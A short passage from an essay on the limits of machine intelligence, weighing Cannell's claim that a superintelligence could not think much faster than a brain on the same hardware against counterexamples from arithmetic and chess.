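In his essay, Cannell predicts a different kind of leveling off. He argues that because the brain is so slow, it had to become extremely efficient in the number of steps it takes, so even a superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware at the same clock speed. This may be roughly true of seeing and moving, which evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve. But it is clearly false of arithmetic, where Moravec estimated that a person performs less than one instruction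 per second.

LeCun and his colleagues argue that people notice few such weaknesses because they judge ability by human standards. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, who seems extraordinarily good at chess only compared with other people. The best chess programs beat him easily, and some run on a phone.
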